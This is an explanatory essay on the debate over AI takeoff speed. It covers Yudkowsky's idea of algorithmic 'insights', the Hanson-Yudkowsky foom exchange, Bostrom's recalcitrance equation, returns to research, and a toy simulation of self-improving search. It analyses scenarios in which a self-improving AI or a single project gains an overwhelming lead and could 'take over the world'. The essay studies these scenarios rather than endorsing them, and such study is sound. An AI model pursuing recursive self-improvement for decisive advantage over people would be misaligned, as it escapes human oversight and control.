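# The "insights" model of AI takeoff: can single algorithmic discoveries make many problems cheap to solve?

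## What is an "insight" in the debate about AI takeoff?

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) with roughly human ability to AI with far greater ability. Researchers disagree about how long it would take and how much warning there would be. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI progress consists of a few major discoveries or thousands of small improvements. In November 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that reduces the work needed to solve a whole range of problems. He listed insight among five reasons why AI progress might jump.

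The insights that matter most for AI concern algorithms. An algorithm is a procedure of definite steps that leads from a question to an answer, and two algorithms can reach the same answer with very different amounts of computation. Suppose you want to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million. Reading from the top takes half a million comparisons on average. If you instead check the middle of the list, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat, you need about twenty. The computer is the same in both cases, so the gain is in algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance.

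### Fast progress and discontinuous progress

A fast takeoff takes days to months and a slow one takes years or more, though writers draw the lines in different places. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the terms, lists about a dozen usages. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts minutes, hours or days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year stretch before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense can still end with an economy that doubles every year.

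A discontinuity, by contrast, is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. The research group AI Impacts measures its size in years of past progress. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) gives the example of computer chess, where the best programs' ratings rose in 2007 by slightly more than five years' worth of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) singles out larger jumps, worth more than a century of progress at previous rates.

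Progress can be very fast without any such jump. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles in twelve months, then in eleven, then in ten, and so on down to one. After six and a half years the measure has risen about 4,000-fold, yet each doubling took only one month less than the one before. AI Impacts makes this point about AI that helps to build better AI. Such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, although people living through it might find it hard to tell the difference. A jump can also happen without much of a takeoff, since a single discovery might deliver ten years of progress overnight and the old trend might then resume.

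The term "slow takeoff" causes confusion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because in a smooth takeoff AI speeds up AI development all along, so a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner than a sharp one.

### How the 2008 debate arose

Yudkowsky worked out his list while arguing with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University with whom he shared a blog. In June 2008 Hanson used the great accelerations of the past (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) to estimate what the next one would look like. Yudkowsky replied that the human brain, which did the inventing, had stayed much the same throughout history. An AI that could redesign itself would remove that constant, and he saw no reason to expect the old growth curves to apply. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was setting a new, untested theory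 against well-tried ideas from the study of economic growth. At a conference in Oxford, Hanson suggested checking the theory against recorded growth rates, which Yudkowsky later admitted had never occurred to him.

Hanson reopened the debate on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to privately use its tools to improve its tools until it can "take over the world". He asked what would persuade an investor to believe the company. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding a few years later and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ones.

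By 18 November, Hanson had estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He believed Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. He also listed points on which he thought they agreed, including that hand-coded AI would rest on "a few big and lots of little insights". They differed over how much of the total progress the big insights supply. Economists and AI forecasters now discuss this as lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large improvements rather than many small ones.

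The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a very rapid takeoff by one AI system. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the exchange as still iconic among people who think about AI takeoff, though Christiano has since replaced Hanson as the leading defender of the gradual view.

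### Yudkowsky's definition and his examples

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (24 November 2008) defines an insight as "a chunk of knowledge" that reduces the resources needed to solve "a whole range of governed problems". The governed problems are the ones that the insight makes easier to solve.

Yudkowsky's main example is calculus, the mathematics of changing quantities. Newton used it to work out how planets move, but calculus is not specific to planets and was later applied to heat, fluids and electricity. For him, having the insight means understanding what is good about an idea apart from the first problem it solved. Some ideas are more general than calculus. Mathematical physics is a broader idea, and mathematics is broader still.

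Evolution has produced a few things of the same kind without any understanding. The ribosome is the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and assembles proteins from them. When it first evolved, it could build far more proteins than the cell was making, so every later adaptation that needed a new protein was easier to evolve. Yudkowsky regards the ribosome as only "something like insight" because evolution still had to find each new protein by trial and error. A strong human insight often removes the search altogether. For example, someone who knows the quadratic formula can calculate the roots of an equation directly instead of searching for them.

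For contrast, he offers a parable about creatures that evolve arithmetic. One mutation lets them add 5 to things, which helps them survive. Another lets them add 6 to odd numbers. These special cases accumulate until they cover nearly every sum the creatures meet. General addition would then bring no reproductive advantage, so it never evolves. A creature that stores every sum of two numbers below 100 needs 10,000 facts and still can't add 1 to 100, whereas a child who learns the 100 sums of single digits and the rule for carrying can add numbers of any length. But the general rule is only worth having if new sums keep coming up, so the value of an insight depends on which problems people need to solve as well as on the knowledge itself.

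### Cascades, cycles, recursion and "magic"

Yudkowsky's other four sources of discontinuity are easy to confuse with insight, partly because they often occur together.

In a cascade, one development makes a different one possible. Farming tied people to one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debt, and so, on Yudkowsky's reading of history, to writing. No single step has to be large. People or natural selection may search at a steady pace and still produce what looks like a leap, if each discovery happens to put another within easy reach.

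A cycle repeatedly feeds its output back into its input in the same way. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from graphite and uranium in Chicago in 1942. Whether its chain reaction died out or grew depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. At *k* = 0.9994, one fission leads to about 1,700 in all before the chain dies out. At *k* = 1.0006, the value Fermi reached, the reaction grows until someone stops it. He let it run for 28 minutes with the intensity doubling every two minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold. The change from a reaction that would die out to one that would grow took one more layer of uranium, much like the 56 below it.

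A reader commented under the post that the comparison favoured Hanson, if anyone, because Fermi had a tested theory and knew in advance which layer would make the reactor critical. This objection seems fair. The reactor is good evidence that a smooth process can have a hidden threshold, but Yudkowsky had not calculated where the threshold for AI might lie.

In a post the next day, Yudkowsky added recursion, in which a system improves the part of itself that does the improving. He noted that the gains could be small. For example, a compiler, which translates other programs into machine code, might also speed them up and be run on itself. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, it can find slightly more speed-ups in the same time, so a second pass brings the total to 24% and a third to 24.8%, but the total never passes 25%. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a more ambitious program of the early 1980s,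 could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including its rules for writing rules. It won a championship at a war game and then ran out of improvements. Yudkowsky thought it had recursion but lacked insight. Lenat drew a different lesson and turned to Cyc, a vast store of hand-entered knowledge.

Yudkowsky uses "magic" to mean whatever nobody can foresee. Victorians imagining the future thought of flying machines and giant engines, but not nanotechnology. The idea is a reasonable warning against confident upper limits, but it describes no mechanism and gives no basis for estimates.

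The relation between insights and cycles matters most for takeoff. Yudkowsky observes that insights cascade, but "they don't quite cycle". Calculus led to a great deal of later mathematics, but no one can repeat Newton's step to make calculus twice as powerful, then three times. An insight that cuts the work needed to solve a problem from 100 units to 5 does so once; applying it again does not cut the work to a quarter of a unit. He accepts that a self-improving AI would therefore have to invent a new improvement each time, and so could not grow as smoothly as a chain reaction. He suggests that one could still ask how many further improvements each improvement sets off on average, but discoveries differ so much that he knew of no common unit for counting them.

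### Two quantities

*[SEQ RERUN] Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a later notice of the post, repeats a one-sentence summary that describes an insight as information that makes many other problems easier. The summary doesn't specify how much easier or how many problems, so it covers everything from calculus to a handy shortcut. Comparing insights requires both quantities.

Suppose there are 1,000 problems to solve, and each takes 100 units of effort, for a total of 100,000. Someone spends 5,000 units finding an insight that reduces the effort for 600 of the problems to 5 units each. Those 600 now take 3,000 units in all, while the other 400 still take 40,000. Including the 5,000 spent on the discovery, the total is 48,000. The whole job therefore takes 48% of the original effort, even though most of the problems now take only 5% of what they did before. The share of effort spent on the 400 problems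 the insight doesn't help with rises from 40% to 83%.

In general, let *g* be the governed share of the original cost, *s* the factor by which the insight cuts it, and *d* the cost of discovery as a fraction of the original total. The overall gain is then

1 / ((1 − *g*) + *g*/*s* + *d*).

With *g* = 0.6, *s* = 20 and *d* = 0.05, this gives 1/0.48, or about 2.1. Without the discovery term, the formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. The table varies the example while keeping discovery at 5,000 units.

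| Effect of the insight | Total cost | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 problems fall from 100 units to 5 | 48,000 | 2.1 times |
| 600 problems fall to nothing | 45,000 | 2.2 times |
| 900 problems fall from 100 units to 20 | 33,000 | 3.0 times |
| 1 problem falls to nothing | 104,900 | a loss |
| All 1,000 problems fall from 100 units to 95 | 100,000 | none |

Once the reduction is large, making it larger hardly helps, and a modest reduction across a wider range of problems helps more. However, an insight only has to be discovered once, so a second batch of 1,000 problems with the same mix would take 43,000 units under the original insight. The total also applies only if all 1,000 problems must be solved. Someone with fixed resources who can choose to work only on problems the insight applies to can solve twenty times as many as before.

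### Hard cases

A trick that makes a single problem almost effortless to solve doesn't meet the definition because it has no range, and in the table it saves less effort than it took to find. But a single operation can make up much of a field's work. Training a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, consists largely of multiplying large grids of numbers, so a trick for that operation would reach nearly the whole field. A better measure of range than the number of problems is their share of total effort. Range should also include any problem that people can translate into the one they have solved. The NP-complete problems are an extreme case, since a fast method for one would yield a fast method for all.

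A method that reduces the work on every problem by 5% meets Yudkowsky's definition as worded, but it is hard to believe he had such a method in mind. Leaving aside the work of discovering them, sixteen such methods applied in succession would reduce the 100,000 units to about 44,000, compared with 43,000 for the large insight. Total progress is about the same but much less lumpy, so the amount of progress over some period cannot by itself settle the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

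The most awkward case is an old idea that becomes useful only once computers are large enough. Say the usual method needs *n*² steps for a problem of size *n*, and a newer one needs 1,000 × *n*. At size 100 the newer method takes ten times as many steps, and people may reasonably forget about it. At size 1,000 the two are equal. At size one million the newer method takes a thousand times fewer steps, although nobody has learned anything new. The knowledge was an insight all along, but how much it reduced computation depended on the hardware, so decades can pass between the discovery and its benefit.

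AI Impacts raises the possibility that one simple algorithm is the key to intelligence, and that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, may already be that algorithm. The remaining work would then mostly be building enough hardware, which people usually expect to bring steady progress. If the algorithm is still missing, its discovery might bring a jump in progress, and a larger one if the computers it needs are already running. Forecasters use the term "overhang" for resources that are in place before the method that can use them.

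## How could one insight set off a takeoff?

One insight could set off a takeoff in two ways. It could be the single missing piece that lets AI use the computers, data and skills people have already built up. Or it could make AI good enough at AI theory to make its own discoveries, each of which helps it make the next. The first route could take a system past human level in one jump, but the gains would end once the system had made full use of those existing resources. The second could continue for much longer, provided the AI gets better at finding improvements at least as fast as they become harder to find.

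### The last missing piece

The first route comes from chapter 4 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, gives his basic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

A system's rate of improvement equals optimization power (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). If recalcitrance falls to a hundredth of its old value while the effort stays the same, progress becomes a hundred times faster. This equation is true by definition, so the debate is about how the two quantities will change.

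Bostrom thinks recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, could be extremely low if programmers take a long time to find one key insight while the rest of the system improves. Suppose a machine needs a method of general reasoning to do a scientist's job, and nobody has found one. For twenty years engineers improve its memory, vision and command of language, but it still can't do the job. Then someone finds the method, and the lab already has enough computers to run 10,000 copies of the resulting system. On the first day the lab has the equivalent of 10,000 scientists, so AI has gone directly from below human level to far above it.

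Most of the jump in this example comes from hardware that the lab acquired gradually, so an earlier insight would have produced a steady climb instead. If someone had found the same method when the lab's computers could run only a tenth of a copy, the system would have started out slower than a person and improved as the lab bought more machines.

Data can accumulate in the same way. Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at enormous speed. It could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks and would then know far more than any human.

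A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks why such a machine wouldn't already have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. Likewise, if more computers help and are cheap, developers will probably have bought them before the system reaches human level. This is a strong objection, and the history of language models supports it for text, because developers trained them on much of the public web from early on. Another commenter replies that weaker systems may be unable to use the resource at all, just as a machine that can't read can't use a library. But this commenter admits that something else must then explain why the ability to read would arrive suddenly.

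A system can also appear to jump when nobody has discovered anything. Bostrom describes a program with two parts, one full of specialised tricks and one that reasons more generally, which always uses the better of their two answers. Suppose the specialised part scores a steady 100, while the general part starts at 10 and doubles every year. The program's score stays at 100 for three years while the general part climbs to 20, 40 and 80, then rises to 160 in the fourth year and 320 in the fifth. Someone who saw only the program's score would think progress had just begun in the fourth year.

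A commenter in the discussion under the guide also questions the idea of a late insight, writing that such insights are conceivable but seem to happen rarely on a large scale, and that the same story would fit any other project just as well. In his argument, Bostrom describes what would follow if AI lacked exactly one piece, but he gives no evidence that it does. If three pieces are missing, finding the first may change very little, because the reserves become usable only when the last is found.

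### When AI can do AI theory

The second route, which needs no reserves, begins when AI research is itself one of the problems the insight makes easier, so that further insights become easier to find. An AI finds a better way to train AI systems, its developers use that method to build a successor, and the successor finds the next improvement sooner. Each discovery still works only once, as Yudkowsky conceded about calculus, but it improves the system's general ability, which the system can use to look for something different each time.

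Whether one insight sets off a takeoff depends heavily on how much of the improvement work the AI does itself. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its improvement. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to illustrate how far an ordinary tool is from that point. Suppose Google makes web searches 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching the web. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next one arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. Google's products would have to organise its employees' thoughts, drive their cars and do much else before a 10% improvement made the staff nearly 10% more productive.

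Bostrom expects the effort behind AI to grow sharply around human level, first because investors take notice and later because the AI contributes. A commenter under the guide found this too vague, since effort on many projects increases all the time without usually turning one of them into a rival to the rest of the world. The argument depends on how fast the effort grows and how far away the crossover is, but Bostrom's chapter gives no numbers for either.

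### What keeps the feedback going

A self-improvement loop can produce little total gain. Yudkowsky's example is an optimizing compiler that speeds itself up by 20% and then tops out at 25%, because each round adds only a fifth as much as the one before. If *a* is the first gain and *k* is the ratio of each gain to the previous one, the total gain is *a*/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1, here 0.2/0.8, or 25%. If *k* were 0.9, the compiler would end up three times as fast as it began. If *k* were exactly 1, every round would add another 20% of the original speed, without limit. If *k* were 1.1, the compiler would reach about 230 times its original speed after fifty rounds.

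The letter *k* comes from Fermi's nuclear pile, where the chain reaction also needed a *k* above 1 to keep growing. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, similarly asks whether an improvement in AI leads, on average, to further improvement larger than itself.

But *k* doesn't measure how long a generation takes. In Fermi's pile, 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. Because the reaction depended on these late neutrons, its rate doubled only every two minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

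Yudkowsky uses the distinction to separate three broad outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1, because most problems require exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance. In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson. In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 for improvements that take effect quickly, such as changes to the AI's own software, which don't require new chip factories. He warns that these are points on a spectrum that combines several separate questions.

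*Why AI may not foom*, a post from 2012, objects that the comparison with the pile gives no timescale for AI, and the prompt-neutron figures support this. It also questions whether minds work through bursts of insight that either die out or multiply. People who run out of quick ideas keep thinking, and an AI could fall back on a slower search. A *k* below 1 would then slow progress but not necessarily stop it.

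In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky tests whether a loop is strong by asking how much faster a process would run if it were given much more of its own output. Suppose someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest. Their income rises once, to $100,500, and further windfalls change nothing. If they reinvested the interest, every windfall would raise their future income. Yudkowsky guessed that computer chips from ten years in the future would barely speed up Intel's engineers, perhaps cutting the time between doublings from eighteen months to seventeen. A commenter disagreed, arguing that engineers need modern computers to simulate modern chips.

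### When each improvement is harder than the last

The easiest improvements usually come first, so a good model has to allow for increasing difficulty. *Why AI may not foom* ranks all possible improvements from most to least gain per unit of work, then divides them into tiers that each double the quality of the AI's software. An AI twice as good does twice as much research in a month, so whether progress speeds up depends on how much more work each tier needs than the one before.

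Suppose the first tier takes the AI a year and doubles its speed. If the second tier needs twice as much work, the AI also finishes it in a year, and growth is steady. The second tier would take nine months if it needed one and a half times as much work as the first, and eighteen months if it needed three times as much. Growth therefore speeds up if the work less than doubles from one tier to the next, and slows down if it more than doubles. One large insight can span several tiers, and a 1,000-fold gain covers about ten.

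In the model, the difficulties themselves are unknown. The post compares them to whether an efficient algorithm exists for some task, which has a definite mathematical answer even if nobody knows it.

The post does offer one rough estimate of speed. If by 2080 an AI matches the whole world community of AI researchers, and its software embodies 80 years of their work, then it adds one more year's worth of progress per year, a return of 1/80. The post puts the doubling time at about 58 years, but a return of 1/80 (1.25%) gives about 55. The difference probably comes from rounding the return to 1.2%, which gives 58.

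The estimate depends far more on its assumptions than on that slip. It assumes that the AI has a fixed amount of hardware and starts out only as fast as its human counterparts. In the post's model, ten times as much hardware produces ten times as much research, which would cut the doubling time to about five and a half years. That assumes the AI can divide the work perfectly among its computers. The estimate also treats software quality as proportional to years of research. This assumption makes tier difficulty exactly double and prevents growth from speeding up or slowing down.

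The modern form of the condition uses *r*, the returns to research, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling that input makes the methods four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, the input must quadruple to make the methods twice as efficient.

If the AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, doubling the efficiency of its methods lets the same computers run twice as many copies or run them twice as fast, so research proceeds at twice the rate. The next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, which at the doubled rate takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. That number is below 1 exactly when *r* is above 1, and each doubling then takes less time than the one before. This is the same condition as difficulty less than doubling from one tier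 to the next. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Work in each tier, compared with the one before | Time for second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 24 months | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 14 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 11 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 8.5 months | 3.3 years |

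Small differences in *r* around 1 have large effects after ten doublings, so researchers try to estimate *r* from records of past work. The starting pace also matters, because *r* determines only how the pace changes. If *r* is 2 in the example of the AI in 2080, the first doubling takes about 23 years, and growth becomes explosive after about 80 years. With a hundred times the hardware and the same perfect division of work, growth becomes explosive in less than ten months.

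The calculation also holds *r* constant, but *r* must eventually fall because no method can become more efficient forever. And it assumes that research depends only on the AI's own work. If each improvement requires a six-month experiment, efficiency can't double every month, however clever the AI becomes.

### A fast takeoff without a large insight

In these equations, a tier can consist of one big insight or a thousand minor adjustments. If *r* is high enough, takeoff is fast either way.

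*Sustained Strong Recursion* contains an extreme example. Yudkowsky imagines that everybody, chip engineers included, is a simulated mind running on the chips that those engineers design. Chips double in speed after every eighteen months of the engineers' own experience. The first doubling takes eighteen months by the calendar. Everyone now thinks twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, and the one after that four and a half. The sum of all these periods is only 36 months. In symbols, if *y* is the time the engineers have experienced and *t* is calendar time, then (in suitable units)

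d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*),

and *y* goes to infinity when *t* reaches the constant *C*. Real chips would reach physical limits first. Even a long stall would pass quickly, however. To engineers running 64 times as fast as people, ten years without progress would last about two months by the calendar.

Yudkowsky considers the scenario unrealistic, and also not very interesting because it makes minds faster but not smarter. Still, it shows that ordinary improvements can produce a fast takeoff if they feed back strongly into research. It assumes that each doubling takes the engineers the same effort, but *Why AI may not foom* points out that research budgets in the chip industry have risen greatly over the years. If each doubling needs more work than the last, the acceleration is weaker. The scenario also assumes that the engineers' robots and sensors speed up along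 with their minds. *Superintelligence 6* reports a criticism from the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects slower processes to hold back faster thought before long.

### A search that produces jumps

The tier model ranks improvements by value for effort. A real AI would have to find them, and might miss a large one until it could search more widely. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* (niplav, 2020) simulates such a search to see whether self-improvement would produce discontinuities.

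The model represents possible algorithms as points on a grid. Each point's value is how good that algorithm is at searching. niplav assigned the values by adapting a program that generates artificial mountain ranges, so neighbouring points usually have similar values and high values cluster in peaks. The AI starts at a random point. At every step, its resources grow by 0.1%, and it moves to the best adjacent point if that is an improvement. It then examines every point in a box around itself, which is larger for a more intelligent AI, and moves to the best one it finds.

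In this model, an AI may stay on a local peak for hundreds of steps while its growing resources slowly widen the box. When the box eventually reaches a higher peak, the AI jumps there at once. Its new intelligence then gives it a much larger box, which may include an even higher peak.

niplav ran the model 14 times, each for 2,048 steps, on grids with between one and eight dimensions. Nine runs had at least one discontinuity after the first step. Of these, four had one, four had two and one had three. In one four-dimensional run, the second jump made the system about 16 times as intelligent. The steady growth in resources, by comparison, adds up to less than an eightfold gain over a whole run.

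The nine runs with discontinuities used the nine largest grids, each with more than a million points. The other five grids each had fewer than 300,000. niplav suggests that larger spaces produce later and larger jumps, although the run with the most dimensions had two early, medium-sized jumps. Small grids may also run out of peaks too soon. On one that niplav lists as having no discontinuity, the AI's score went from 11 to 246 in three steps and then rose only with the background growth. One could reasonably call that early rise a jump too, so the number of runs with discontinuities depends partly on how one treats the start of a run.

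The simulation is weak evidence about AI, as niplav admits, rating confidence in the piece as "highly unlikely". The space of real algorithms is very different from a small grid. Most possible programs are useless and a few may be superb, whereas the terrain generator gives most points fairly similar values. niplav also ran each setting only once, on a laptop. The number of points in the box grows roughly with the square of the AI's intelligence, so an AI twice as intelligent examines about four times as many algorithms. This rule, which niplav calls pretty much arbitrary, builds strong feedback into the model from the start.

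The model shows that steady growth in search power can produce sudden gains if good algorithms lie in separate clusters. That clustering is an assumption of the model. niplav hoped that sceptics would change the code and find conditions under which the sudden gains disappear.

### Lump size and the lead over rivals

Whether progress comes in jumps matters most when several projects compete. Suppose the best methods become 1,000 times as efficient over some period. If the whole gain comes from one insight, the only project that has it is 1,000 times as efficient as its rivals. If the gain comes in ten equal steps, each roughly doubles efficiency, and a project three steps ahead of its nearest rival is about eight times as efficient. If it comes in 100 equal steps, each multiplies efficiency by about 1.0715, and a three-step lead makes a project about 23% more efficient than its nearest rival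 (1.0715³ ≈ 1.23).

These figures compare methods only. If the owner of the large insight has a tenth of its rival's computing power, its overall lead is still 100-fold, so a small company could overtake a large one. If its method were only 23% better, the small company would remain far behind.

Even when progress comes in many small steps, feedback can widen the gap between projects. Suppose two projects follow the same smooth path, one three months behind the other. While efficiency doubles every year, the leader is 19% more efficient. If efficiency later doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes it eight times as efficient, though neither project has made a large discovery.

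The 1,000-fold lead also lasts only as long as the owner keeps the insight secret. Hanson argues that technical ideas usually leak between companies through conferences and staff who change employers. *Why AI may not foom* doubts that research an AI does on itself would leak the same way. A single powerful idea may be easier to steal than a hundred small improvements, since one departing employee could explain it in an afternoon. Small improvements may also be useless in another system if they depend on the details of the original.

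## Why expect a few large insights, and why expect many small ones?

Nobody can yet observe whether future AI progress will come from a few large insights or many small ones, so both sides argue by comparison. Yudkowsky compares AI with the evolution of the human brain, where a modest change in design seems to have had enormous effects. Hanson compares it with other technologies, where most gains have been small. Christiano adds that when many well-funded people search a field, they leave few large gains for anyone else to find.

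### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's argument begins with the similarity between human brains and those of other primates. In a passage that *Why AI may not foom* quotes, he puts the human brain at only three times the size expected for a primate with our bodies, and the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning, at six times.

Humans and chimpanzees differ greatly in ability, though. In a written debate with Christiano in September 2021, Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology but less than 10% of the effect on the world. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains later handled the physics, chemistry and metallurgy of a nuclear plant. In the terms of Yudkowsky's 2008 definition, a small piece of design made an enormous range of problems easier.

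Evolution also doesn't seem to have needed much more time for each successive gain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky says that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. He admits in a footnote that this is "incredibly oversimplified". He concludes from all three points that some small changes have very wide effects, and that AI developers may come across one.

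*Why AI may not foom* questions whether a single change made humans more intelligent than other apes. Their brains may differ in the amount of tissue that handles abstract thought, the density of neurons, the connections between them, processing speed, the habit of thinking abstractly, and mental "software". If these factors multiply, a 20% increase in each would roughly triple intelligence (1.2⁶ ≈ 3) without any large step. The post also points out that evolution could work on all six, whereas an AI confined to its existing computers can improve only its software. The human case is therefore weak evidence about how hard software improvements are to find.

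In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently. He thinks a human who grew up without any culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. In his view, humans are more capable because they learn discoveries from each other, mostly by sitting next to someone, watching, and trying to do the same. This takes good observation, the ability to map another person's movements onto one's own, and fine control of the hands. Speech also takes fine control of the mouth. Chimpanzees fall a little short on each of these, and Hanson sees no need for a new brain architecture to explain the gap.

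A small calculation shows how much a modest improvement in copying could do. Suppose each generation invents ten techniques and passes on half of all it knows. The stock of techniques then levels off at 20. If people pass on 90%, it levels off at 100, and if they pass on 99%, at 1,000. (The sum is the one for the self-improving compiler, *a*/(1 − *k*), with *k* as the share passed on.)

So Hanson's account weakens the case for a single brilliant piece of brain design, but it leaves room for a sudden rise in ability, since he says that our ancestors crossed a threshold. The rise need not be quick by human standards. At 99%, the stock takes about 300 generations to come within 5% of its limit. Yudkowsky answers that even 10,000 years is an eyeblink in evolutionary time. By analogy, he expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to precede AI that is great at it by a month, or possibly an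 hour. But the comparison doesn't establish how to convert evolutionary time into laboratory time. And if culture made the difference, AI that learns from human writing already starts with a good deal of it.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano accepts that humans gained power very suddenly, but he doesn't expect AI to do the same. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction. The ability to build reactors was a side effect, and side effects can change abruptly because nothing is steadily improving them. AI developers work steadily to make their systems more useful, so he expects them to develop and sell something like general reasoning while those systems are still weak.

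Yudkowsky thinks this shows only that AI could go differently. He argues that because humans exist, the space of possible minds must contain small changes with very wide effects, whatever evolution was selecting for. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepts this but asks whether human developers would fail to find such changes. That seems to be the right question, because if a change is easy to find, developers will use it early, when the system it improves is still weak. A jump to great ability therefore requires a simple, powerful change that everybody misses for years.

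The evolutionary argument has persuaded few people outright. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's answer, yet its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects a related analogy, that AI training will produce something that outpaces training, just as evolution produced human learning, which then outpaced evolution.

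### Most innovations are small

Hanson bases his case for small improvements on studies of innovation in general, which find that most of the value comes from many small innovations, with a few larger ones now and then. He cites records of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. Performance didn't rise perfectly smoothly, but the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total gain.

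Hanson argues that most improvements are small because most tools each provide little of the total value. In schools, jobs and companies, most of the value lies in specific tools, and only a little in the most general ones. An innovation usually improves one tool by some percentage, so a 50% improvement to a tool that provides 1% of the value adds 0.5% to the total. Big ideas also tend to need many smaller ones before they work, which spreads out their effect. Hanson accepts that there are exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

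Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. Hanson gives the example of a technology with an average wait of 200 years. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance is about 0.5% every year, including next year. If it instead needs 100 equal discoveries that arrive independently, with the same average total wait, the actual wait will typically differ from 200 years by about 200/√100, or 20 years. Arrival within the next five years is then practically impossible. But this reassures only someone who knows roughly how many of the 100 discoveries have already been made. Hanson thought in 2019 that experienced AI researchers could tell they were not almost there.

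### What citations measure

Hanson's most concrete evidence is about research citations. If some fields advanced in much larger lumps than others, he would expect citations in those fields to be more unequal, with a few papers getting most of them. But he relies on a finding that most fields have the same distribution of citations once you divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year. That distribution is roughly lognormal (the logarithms of the counts form a bell curve).

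*Lumpiness*, a wiki page about Hanson's use of the word, asks why a curve with such a long tail doesn't count as lumpy. The answer depends on which part of the curve one considers. On a lognormal curve with a standard deviation of 1.1 in the natural logarithm, for example, the top 1% of papers would receive about 11% of all citations, a modest-sounding share, but the top 10% would receive about 43%. *Lumpiness* also asks why a takeoff would need AI to be lumpier than other fields, when ordinary lumpiness might be enough.

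Hanson himself raised a further problem, which is that citations may follow an advance's rank within its field and not its size. The best discovery might be ten times as useful as the second best in one field and a thousand times as useful in another. If researchers simply cite the best work most, both fields could have identical citation curves. Hanson thinks this would be a surprising coincidence. It seems less surprising given that researchers in every field have reference lists of limited length, and can't cite a paper a thousand times because it was a thousand times as useful.

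Small insights can also add up to a large jump. *Lumpiness* describes a case in which most of them hardly improve the AI, until one acts like a missing gear that gets the whole machine working. In the development of the first atomic bomb, many separate advances each added nothing to the explosive yield on their own, but together they raised it from zero to about 22 kilotons. In such a case, measuring the size of each discovery would not warn anyone of the jump.

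Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without studying human games and surpassed all earlier Go programs. Yudkowsky counted it as strong evidence for his side. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of the distribution of earthquake sizes. He is right that a long-tailed distribution will occasionally produce an advance as large as AlphaGo Zero. But someone could give the same reply after any single event, including an insight that sets off a takeoff.

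### Is intelligence an unusual technology?

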